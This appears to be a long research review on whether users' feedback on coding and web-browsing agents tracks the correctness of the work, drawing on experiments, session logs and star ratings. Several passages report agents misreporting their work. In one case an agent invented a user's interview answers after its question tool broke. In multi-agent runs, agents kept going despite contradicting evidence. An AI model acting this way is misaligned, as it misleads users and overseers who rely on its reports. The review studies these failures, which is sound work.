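A rater who waits 50 steps misses at most 0.5% of the value when γ is 0.9, and at most 60% when γ is 0.99. Judging soon after the outcome is therefore fine for a price discount that either works or doesn't, but poor for security or maintainability, where much of the value comes late.

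### When the agent runs the code

Coding agents add a complication, because the agent gets the results of running the code before the user does. An experiment by Chen and colleagues with GitHub Copilot and the coding agent OpenHands shows how much this can improve the work. The 20 participants all used Copilot at least weekly, and none had used a coding agent before. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on one type of task: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to a software library, or fixing a bug in one. The data and bug-fixing tasks came from benchmark problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

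Users produced 12 correct solutions with the agent (60%) and 5 with Copilot (25%; p = 0.02). For correct solutions, the agent's users spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time, while Copilot's users spent 25.1 (p = 0.01). Including the time the agent spent working, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved users effort but didn't finish sooner.

Some of the gain probably came from the agent's ability to run the code itself. It could read the errors and try again, which left fewer visible failures for the user to judge. With Copilot, participants spent a lot of time installing the right software versions before they could run anything, and they pasted error messages into the chat.

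Users still caught some errors by looking at results. One participant, who was adding a dark mode to a charting library, told the agent that the dark mode couldn't be switched off. Another asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A working demonstration may not reveal a deletion like that if it doesn't use the missing functions.

Participants understood the agent's output less well, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), though one described the output as "kind of hidden". *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found a similar gap between performance and comprehension among people using Copilot in existing codebases. Those who repeatedly inspected and tested the generated changes understood the code better, but this may be because stronger programmers check more.

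However, the experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't measure how sensitive feedback is to correctness. They graded the final code but don't report whether participants believed it was correct. Eight people failed to produce a correct solution with the agent, and their feedback could have been anywhere from very informative to useless, depending on how many of them knew they had failed.

The time measure has a related gap. For the agent, Chen and colleagues added up the time between the end of its work and the user's next message. This leaves out any checking after the agent's last reply, when the user decides whether to accept the result.

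### From small programs to long jobs

These experiments mostly used work that a person could check in a few minutes. BigCodeArena instructed models to put each program in a single file, so there was no existing code to break, and the page on the screen was nearly the whole product. The live-value editor needed a complete program and small example inputs.

Chen and colleagues used large libraries, so their study is the best evidence for realistic projects, but the checks were still fairly small. In one bug-fixing task, the library displayed an object's memory address instead of its settings. The task description gave the expected output, and participants could test for it with a few lines of code. Chen and colleagues also chose the feature tasks partly because participants could easily verify the results. Outcomes in a large codebase can therefore still be easy to judge when a quick check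 covers the request. The experiment isn't evidence about requests that have no such check, or about jobs that take days.

The checks people make in ordinary work may also be weaker. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who write scientific programs and categorized their descriptions of how they check AI-generated code. About 53% described running the code to see whether it produced errors, 23% inspecting the output, 8% comparing it with a known result and 3% using a test suite. Checking that a program runs would catch a crash but miss the error in the letter-pair task, because that program ran without crashing.

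*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, noted that code can pass its tests without being fully correct. It found the favourable results mainly in well-defined tasks.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the size of a program could matter. Suppose each behaviour of a program has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and a user notices every error in the behaviours she looks at. If the program has five behaviours and she looks at all of them, her correctness sensitivity is 1. If a larger program has 20 behaviours and she still looks at five, the chance that something is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, but the chance that she sees an error is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10%. She catches only 29% of the faulty programs, so her sensitivity falls to 0.29.

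Real users might do better than this, because they tend to look at the most important behaviours first and one misunderstanding often causes several errors. They might also do worse, because people don't notice everything they look at. Experiments with silent defects in finished work can test this directly.

Developers can help users catch more faulty jobs by having the agent demonstrate more of what it built. If the user in this example looked at 15 of the 20 behaviours, she would catch 79% of the faulty jobs. But watching 15 demonstrations takes time, and most visitors to the BigCodeArena site spent 30 seconds or less on one program.

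## Experiments on whether people notice errors in finished agent work

Researchers can measure how well people check an agent's work by giving them work that contains errors and recording which ones they find. In the experiments so far, people missed roughly half of the errors that produced no obvious signal, and they were about as confident when they missed an error as when they found one. This limits what developers can learn from user feedback. But the experiments don't show that people miss more errors with agents than with chatbots, because none of them gave the same errors to chat users.

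### Planted errors in small programming tasks

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions, of the kind a gym's booking system might need. The agent wrote each function directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. They could submit a function only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

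The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and visibly failed on the third. The order varied between participants.

In the visible failures, the function typically returned nothing or an empty list. The silent defects violated a less obvious requirement. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have a total of $50 instead of zero. In the room-scheduling task, the code was supposed to merge only overlapping classes, but it also merged classes that ran back to back.

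Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't repair (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for repaired defects and 4.12 for unrepaired ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. A developer who collected these ratings would have learned very little about which functions were wrong.

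The 39% average is close to the 40% catch rate for silent defects assumed in the illustrative calculation of correctness sensitivity, but results varied widely between tasks. The billing error was repaired by 9 of 12 participants, and the scheduling error by only 1 of 12. Suppose 80% of an agent's errors are silent, and users catch 95% of the visible ones and approve all correct work. Sensitivity would then be 0.79 if every silent defect were as easy to catch as the billing error, and 0.26 if every one were as hard as the scheduling error. The 39% average therefore reflects these six defects more than agents in general.

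### Where checking broke down

Most participants did check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look over its work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
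| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, a participant making a general check might have rerun the supplied example, which would not have exposed the error. Even a test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. To find the error, a participant had to test a charge with an equal refund or spot it in the code.

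In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful cases, the participant never produced the output that would have revealed the defect. When participants did produce it through a targeted check, they recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases (86%). This supports the optimistic view's central claim that people respond sensibly to a wrong outcome once they see it, but they first have to think of the right test. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't mix upper and lower case, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail. Another ran some test cases and the required checks, and assumed the code was correct when everything passed.

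User feedback depends on noticing an error more than on repairing it. Participants could have complained about 32 of the 71 defects (45%), including the four they recognised but failed to repair.

### Time, skill and recent failures

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Careful checking and repairing the defect both take time, so the difference exaggerates how much extra checking time would help. Time also doesn't explain why some defects were easier to catch than others. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while participants spent 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task and nearly all missed the error.

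Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. If this holds more widely, people won't become good at checking agents just by using them, and feedback from users who can't program will be especially insensitive to silent defects.

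Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Developers might therefore learn more by asking users how carefully they checked than by asking how sure they are, although finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. The ratings are useful mainly for comparing a person's answers with that person's earlier ones, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others.

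A visible failure may briefly make users more alert to errors. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks differed between the two groups. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the short-lived effect as suggestive, which seems right.

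If the effect is real, it strengthens the pessimistic case. When an agent produces fewer visible failures, its users get fewer reminders to be suspicious, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining silent defects. The illustrative calculation held that share constant, so it would then be too favourable to the improved agent.

Participants repaired 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before, but they chose better what to check and were more likely to recognise an error when a check exposed it. Their confidence barely changed. Seeing the results may have taught them where to look, but every participant saw them, so the improvement could also come from practice. In ordinary work, few users get a list of the errors they missed.

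### What the experiment leaves out

Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified visible failures, but don't give a separate repair rate for them. Checks had to pass before hand-off, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would accept a visible failure if they were allowed to. In a real project they often are, and the agent may tell them that the failing test has nothing to do with its work, as agents often did in *FeatureArc*. Requiring checks to pass also meant that every silent defect came with a passing result, which probably encouraged participants to stop checking.

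The planted errors and the setting also differ from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the detection rate. Two thirds of the functions the agent delivered were wrong, and people who use an agent that is usually right have less reason to look for errors. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described checking less once the system was clearly doing a good job. But a participant in the experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would get more attention. Programmers also know their own projects better than a function they first saw minutes earlier.

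Experiments on finished work test only part of what careful users do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified at least four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it while it works and reviewing the result. A developer who settles the refund rules with the agent beforehand may prevent the billing error instead of having to find it. That would improve the work, but it wouldn't make the developer's approval of the finished code more sensitive to the errors that remain.

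### Three studies of an agent that uses websites

Outside programming, users often have no tests to run, so they rely more on the agent's record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and displays a step-by-step account of its work with screenshots. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

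In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in while it worked. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

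For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The researchers used each kind of summary for different tasks, so the tasks may account for some or all of the difference.

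Participants' reasons are perhaps more useful than the percentages. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's steps looked reasonable or logical. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number off a web page. Watching the agent's steps seems to have distorted the participants' judgment, whereas in Prat's model of transparency, watching an expert's actions distorts what the expert does.

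The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the specification with highlighted evidence and links into the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

| | Original display | New display |
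|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

They express the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results:

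g = J · (average with new display − average with original display) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For the time to detect a wrong answer, the difference is −41 seconds, s is about 62 seconds and J is about 0.97, so g is −0.65. On average, people detected wrong answers about two thirds of a standard deviation sooner with the new display. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

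Overall accuracy rose only slightly (g = 0.18). People made two more correct judgments out of 48, both by accepting correct answers. They detected the same number of wrong answers as before, but were considerably more confident when they missed one (g = 0.85).

With the original display, participants who accepted an answer were more confident in it when it was right than when it was wrong, but this difference disappeared with the new display. Feedback from a thumbs-up button would have become slightly more sensitive to correctness, rising from 0.46 to 0.54, but confidence ratings would no longer have helped a developer find doubtful answers among the accepted ones.

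One likely reason is that the new display repeated the agent's own mistakes. The researchers put a green tick next to a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

The samples are too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for g runs from −1.54 to 0.12 for detection time, from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence in missed errors. A large improvement in accuracy is therefore still possible. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the displays compared with everyday use.

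### Errors in long runs

Errors have more chances to occur in a long run, but the run also produces more evidence of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together, mostly on research questions. They asked where each error began and whether anything in the record had contradicted it before the run failed.

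The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained contradicting evidence before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in front of it but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

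The agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. A new plan often changed the next action but not the false belief behind it. Someone skimming the record of such a run might think the agent had found a problem and dealt with it.

These results support the pessimistic view to the extent that users depend on the agent to tell them what went wrong. An agent that has overlooked evidence is unlikely to mention it in its completion report. Completion reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final message with the log in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some reports also claimed successes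 that the log didn't support.

A report has to leave out some of the log to be useful, but users can't easily tell when something important is missing. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave an AI model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. They didn't test human readers, who might know the project well enough to guess more.

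No people took part in Wang and colleagues' runs, so the study doesn't show what human readers would have noticed. An AI model annotated the runs, and nobody checked its agreement with human annotators. It judged that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs but was never the most direct remedy. This is an estimate from the records, as nobody repeated the runs with a reviewer. Many users would presumably recognise a contradiction if someone pointed to it, as participants in the gym experiment mostly did when their own test exposed a defect, but they might not find it themselves among dozens of routine steps.

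The sample also contains only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain many ignored warnings, and if so, a user who spots a contradiction still can't tell how likely the final answer is to be wrong. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so newer agents may use the evidence they have better.

### The missing comparison with chat answers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides the closest comparison with a single AI answer. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition on a program's result is false. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers looked at short functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If judging an assertion correct counts as approval, they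 approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so correctness sensitivity was 0.23.

Programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Overconfidence in wrong work is therefore not limited to work done by agents. As in the gym experiment, people took longer when they caught an error than when they missed one (123 seconds against 97), but here programming experience didn't predict accuracy.

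Some of the assertions came with a short explanation in plain English, but on average this didn't help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation, but more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). Completion reports also leave out a great deal, so they may have a similar effect, but a comment on one line of code is rather different from a report on an hour's work.

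Sensitivity was 0.23 for assertions, 0.39 for the silent defects in the gym tasks (if participants accepted all the correct code) and 0.46 for the web agent with its original display. It was higher for the agents, even on errors that no check exposed, but the three experiments are hard to compare because they used different errors, different kinds of participants and AI models of different ages. The programmers judging assertions also mainly had to read and reason, while the other participants could run code or search the web, which chat users can do too.

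A fair test would give all participants the same functions, some correct and some with planted defects. Half would get each function as a chat answer to paste in and run, and half would get it as an agent's finished edit, with passing checks and a completion report. The experimenters would record how often each group accepted correct and defective functions. Participants would also have to be able to accept code that fails, which the gym experiment didn't allow.

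Without such a test, the evidence partly supports each hypothesis. People usually recognise a wrong result when they can see it, as the optimistic view requires. As the pessimistic view predicts, they often miss errors that the available checks don't expose, and they don't necessarily miss fewer when the display is better or they feel more confident. But the pessimistic view also requires that agent users miss more of these errors than chat users, which none of these experiments tested.

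## Complaints, kept code and star ratings in real coding sessions

Logs of real coding sessions show how programmers behave in their own projects, where a bad fix has consequences for them, rather than on tasks set by researchers. In these logs, programmers often object to the agent's work and keep more than half of its code. They rarely rate the work, but when they do, they give it about four stars out of five on average. None of these studies measures how sensitive feedback is to correctness, because the logs don't record whether the work was correct. The studies show that users react to many failures, but not how many failures get no reaction.

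### What programmers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for complaints. About 14,800 of the sessions, dated September 2024 to April 2026, come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories. The rest come from an early part of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection, so the two studies share some data.

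An episode counted only if the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted and the developer then objected. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. For each episode, it had to provide a description, a confidence score and quotations with their positions in the session.

This produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. Some were about problems the developer had never complained about, and others were about supposedly skipped steps that the agent might have carried out outside the log. In a second pass, the same model checked each claim against its quotations, which left 16,118 episodes (54%).

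Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes. All the quotations were genuine, and 93% of the episodes were real complaints about a real departure. The experts also read 30 whole sessions and rated how completely the method had captured the complaints in them. The average rating was 1.77 out of 2. A looser second pass would have kept about 74% of the candidates, but when the researchers checked 30 of the extra episodes by hand, 27 were false. The final list therefore seems to be a good record of developers' complaints.

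GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes by type, and its labels matched the experts' on 84% of a sample of 100. An episode can have more than one label:

| What the agent did | All episodes | Agent in a code editor | Agent on the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
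| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Fewer than a fifth of the episodes concern faulty code in the narrow sense. Many of the others are also about correctness, since a feature can run and still do the wrong thing. But some of the instructions that agents disobeyed were about how to work, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation. A company that simply counted complaints would therefore measure a mixture of correctness and working style.

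The 22.6% figure for misreporting is the most relevant to the pessimistic view. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to verify that a task was finished, and the agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because a column was missing. The error revealed the false report within one message, much as the optimists would expect.

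A false report enters the data only if the developer discovers it and says so, so 22.6% is not the share of completion reports that are false. If an agent wrongly reports that refunds work and nobody tries one, there is no episode to count.

### Fewer complaints, and more of them about false reports

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving misreporting rose. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest, because the share can rise even when users find fewer false reports. For example, if 1,000 messages first produced 100 complaints, 20 of them about false reports, and another 1,000 later produced 60 complaints, 15 of them about false reports, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

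A change in the tools people used probably also explains at least part of the growth in the share of misreporting. Command-line sessions have a higher share than editor sessions, and they became more common later in the period. When Tang and colleagues looked at the two kinds of session separately, the share still drifted upward in both, but neither trend was statistically significant.

A move from editors to the command line may also explain part of the fall in complaints. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per turn and editor sessions 0.132, so such a move would lower the average even if agents stayed the same. Complaints about faulty code were roughly seven times as frequent per turn in editors. Agents on the command line might write better code, or fix more of it before the user looks. But people also tend to give them broader, more independent work, and may read less of the result.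 The logs don't show whether complaints fell because there were fewer failures or because fewer people noticed them.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses problems developers work around silently, and that it misses some types more often than others. Developers who see a small coding error in an editor can fix it themselves, but they have to tell the agent if they want it to obey an instruction. The 17.8% for faulty code is therefore probably too low relative to the other types.

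The logs also contain little information about what happened after a complaint, and show a resolution in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. People report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so a developer who says nothing after the second attempt may be satisfied or may have given up.

### Why half of all turns bring an objection

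SWE-chat reports a much higher rate of objections. In its second version (Baumann et al., September 2026), users interrupt the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they push back after it has finished. These figures come only from sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which make up about 69% of the collection.

The pushback rate is about nine times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions. One reason is that they count repeated objections to the same problem as one episode and discard objections without clear evidence of a failure. SWE-chat's broader definition of pushback includes messages that provide missing context or change the requirements, so a programmer who sees a correct checkout page and then asks for the discount to be shown in green can count as pushing back.

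The measurement is also fairly rough. An AI model classified the messages, and its pushback labels matched the human labels in 79 of 100 test cases. Two human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time. The 45.7% is good evidence that users often push back, but small differences between groups of sessions may not mean much.

Some feedback arrives before there is an outcome to observe. In 15% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and ask to start work, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. These users apparently read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code. This can prevent a lot of wasted work, but chat users can also object to a plan, so this kind of feedback isn't an effect of observable outcomes.

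Pushback is most common in work on user interfaces, where the rate is 74% and users can see the result on the screen. (One other group of tasks has the same rate, but most of its messages come from a single project.) This is a better sign for the optimists, though the pushback probably reflects both visible errors and matters of taste, like the BigCodeArena visitor's wish for exciting colours.

A high rate of pushback is compatible with almost any correctness sensitivity. If approval means the absence of pushback, users approve about 54% of turns. Suppose the agent's work is correct in 70% of turns. Users might approve 70% of the correct work and 18% of the wrong work, which gives

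0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.54

and a sensitivity of 0.52. Or they might approve 54% of both, which gives the same total and a sensitivity of zero. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know which turns were correct.

The logs also mostly cover short pieces of work. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, 90% last less than a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasts more than 55 minutes. The rates therefore mostly describe users who see the agent's work in small portions, which is when feedback should be best.

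### Failures that nobody reports

Researchers can find failures that users don't report by having an AI judge read the transcripts. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) applies this method to 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Three AI models tagged each message for signs such as frustration or an acknowledged correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed.

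Potts and Sudhof report a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failed ones the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user clearly did, and 9% were mixed. In most conversations, though, the user sent only one message and so had no real chance to object. In failed conversations with several exchanges, the share without any sign of a problem fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof call all failures without such a sign invisible, but some users may well have noticed the mistake and left without mentioning it.

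The same researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. No real users read the new answers, so this result is better evidence about the kinds of errors models make than about how people would have reacted.

Comparing the 50% of agent turns that drew an objection with the 79% of chat failures that didn't doesn't show that agents get far better feedback, because the first figure is a share of all turns and the second is a share of failures. The equivalent figure for agents would be the share of failed turns after which the user objected, and calculating it requires an independent count of the failures.

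*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce, gives a partial count based on 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. A judge model compared what each agent told its user with the evidence in the transcript, such as test results and error messages. It looked for severe overselling, where an agent made its work look better than the evidence supported, either blatantly or with serious consequences. A second model then argued against every verdict of severe overselling. In the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling.

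In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent invented the answers, recorded a dozen product decisions as the user's own and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user noticed because they had never seen any questions, but an invented test result would have been much harder to notice.

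Tang and colleagues found about 3,600 complaints of misreporting, or roughly 18 per 100 sessions, which is ten times the rate of severe overselling. The rates can differ this much because the judge's severe category leaves out honest mistakes and most false claims with minor consequences. But the judge can find cases the user missed, if the transcript contains the evidence. Counting how many of the judge's cases drew a complaint would give a direct estimate of how often users catch false reports.

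Until then, the best indication for silent defects comes from the gym experiment, whose participants recognised 45% of them. If programmers in real projects recognised the same share and reported every defect they recognised, eleven silent defects would go unreported for every nine that drew a complaint.

### Code that users keep

Complaints require the user to write something, whereas keeping or deleting code leaves a trace anyway. Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits in order and checked which lines were still there when the user committed the code. They calculated two measures:

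coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished

If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 20 itself and the user commits 60 of the remaining 80, efficiency is 60% and survival is 75%. Across SWE-chat, efficiency is 59.4% and survival is 65.4%. Efficiency was 44.3% in the first release, from April 2026. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

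The study compares three ways of working, defined by how much of the committed code the agent writes. In vibe coding, the agent writes at least 99% of it. In collaborative sessions it writes some, but less than 99%, and in human-only sessions it writes none, though it may explain or debug.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Code survival rate | – | 62.6% | 69.9% |
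| Agent's lines that the user deleted or left out | – | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 committed lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe coders keep more of the agent's code, but that code introduces about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the code in human-only sessions. Baumann and colleagues suggest that vibe coders may keep more code because the agent's output suits their requests better, or because they examine it less.

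Simple inattention is not a very good explanation, because vibe coders push back about as often as other users, in roughly 46% of turns, and write more prompt text per committed line. But both readings can be true of different attributes of the code. A user may repeatedly insist that a page behave correctly and never look at how it handles passwords. The code would then deserve to be kept on the grounds the user can judge, but it might still be insecure. The theory of credence goods predicts this pattern.

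Part of the difference in survival may come from how the groups are defined. When a user rewrites some of the agent's lines, the commit gains human-written code, and once that exceeds 1%, the session counts as collaborative. Sessions with a lot of human rewriting therefore fall in the collaborative group, which lowers its survival rate even if the agent's work was equally good in both groups.

The security figures also warrant caution. They come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, and a match does not prove that an attacker could get in. One rule, which accounts for 33% of the matches, flags automated builds that refer to an outside component by a label its owner can later point at different code. That is a real risk, but a different one from leaving a database open to attack. If vibe-coded projects use automated builds more often, the rule would exaggerate the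 gap.

The number of lines in the denominator may matter even more. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits must contain less than a tenth of the lines. Some human-only commits may be very large because they include copied libraries or generated files, which would lower vulnerabilities per line without making the programmers' own code any safer. A comparison of similar changes in similar projects would be more convincing than the factor of 3.8.

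SWE-chat also lacks the clearest rejections, which are probably the most informative reactions to a bad result. The logging tool stores a session together with a commit, so a user who throws away everything the agent did leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues' AI-rated measure of success averages 73.2 out of 100. They estimate that the average would fall to 65.9 if users abandoned 10% of all sessions and each of those scored zero, and to 51.2 if they abandoned 30%. The survival rate leaves out these sessions too.

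### Star ratings and benchmark scores

Asking users for ratings reduces the guesswork about what they think. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings on the OpenHands web platform. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The study covers more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, but users rated only 1,747 sessions (about 5%), with a mean of 4.07 stars.

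The researchers' method, called PULSE, uses the unrated sessions as well. They trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the user's mood, the type of task and whether the agent pushed code to the project's shared copy. They then estimated the average rating for each version of the agent as

estimate = average rating + λ · (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

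The weight λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the actual ratings. Suppose the average rating is 4.07, the model predicts 4.05 for the rated sessions and 3.95 for the unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 4.07 − 0.05 = 4.02. This adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals by almost 40% on average. For the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the interval shrank from [−4.0%, 11.8%] to [2.0%, 8.1%], enough to show that users preferred the newer model.

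PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. They were similar on most features, but users who left a rating had sent noticeably more messages. Users who quit early because they were dissatisfied are therefore less likely to be among the raters, and the prediction can correct for this only if their dissatisfaction shows in the log. Greater precision also doesn't make ratings more sensitive to correctness, because PULSE estimates the ratings users would have given, including any mistakes they would have made.

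Another weakness of the ratings is that users give them as soon as the agent stops, often before trying the work. Raters in the shopping experiment similarly gave their ratings before they learned what they had bought. In the coding sessions, ratings correlated only weakly (0.117) with whether the agent pushed code, one of the few signs in the log that the user wanted to keep the result.

To check ratings against a more objective measure, Chen and colleagues divided the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark, a standard set of problems with automatic scoring. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the difference in ratings on each type of task had a correlation of 0.66 with the difference in benchmark scores. On fixing vaguely described problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead by 14% in ratings and 10% on the benchmark.

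In the second comparison, by contrast, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19% ahead on the benchmark and 18% behind in ratings. The correlation is −0.18 in the paper's table and −0.11 in its text, but recalculating it from the seven pairs in the table gives about +0.30, so even the sign is doubtful.

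The difference between the two comparisons could easily be due to chance. With seven points, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.94, and a correlation of −0.18 has one from about −0.82 to 0.66. The points themselves are also uncertain, since some types of task had as few as 35 ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars (an assumed figure), the difference between two groups of 35 has a margin of error of about 0.56 stars, or 14% of the average rating, which is larger than several of the differences in the table.

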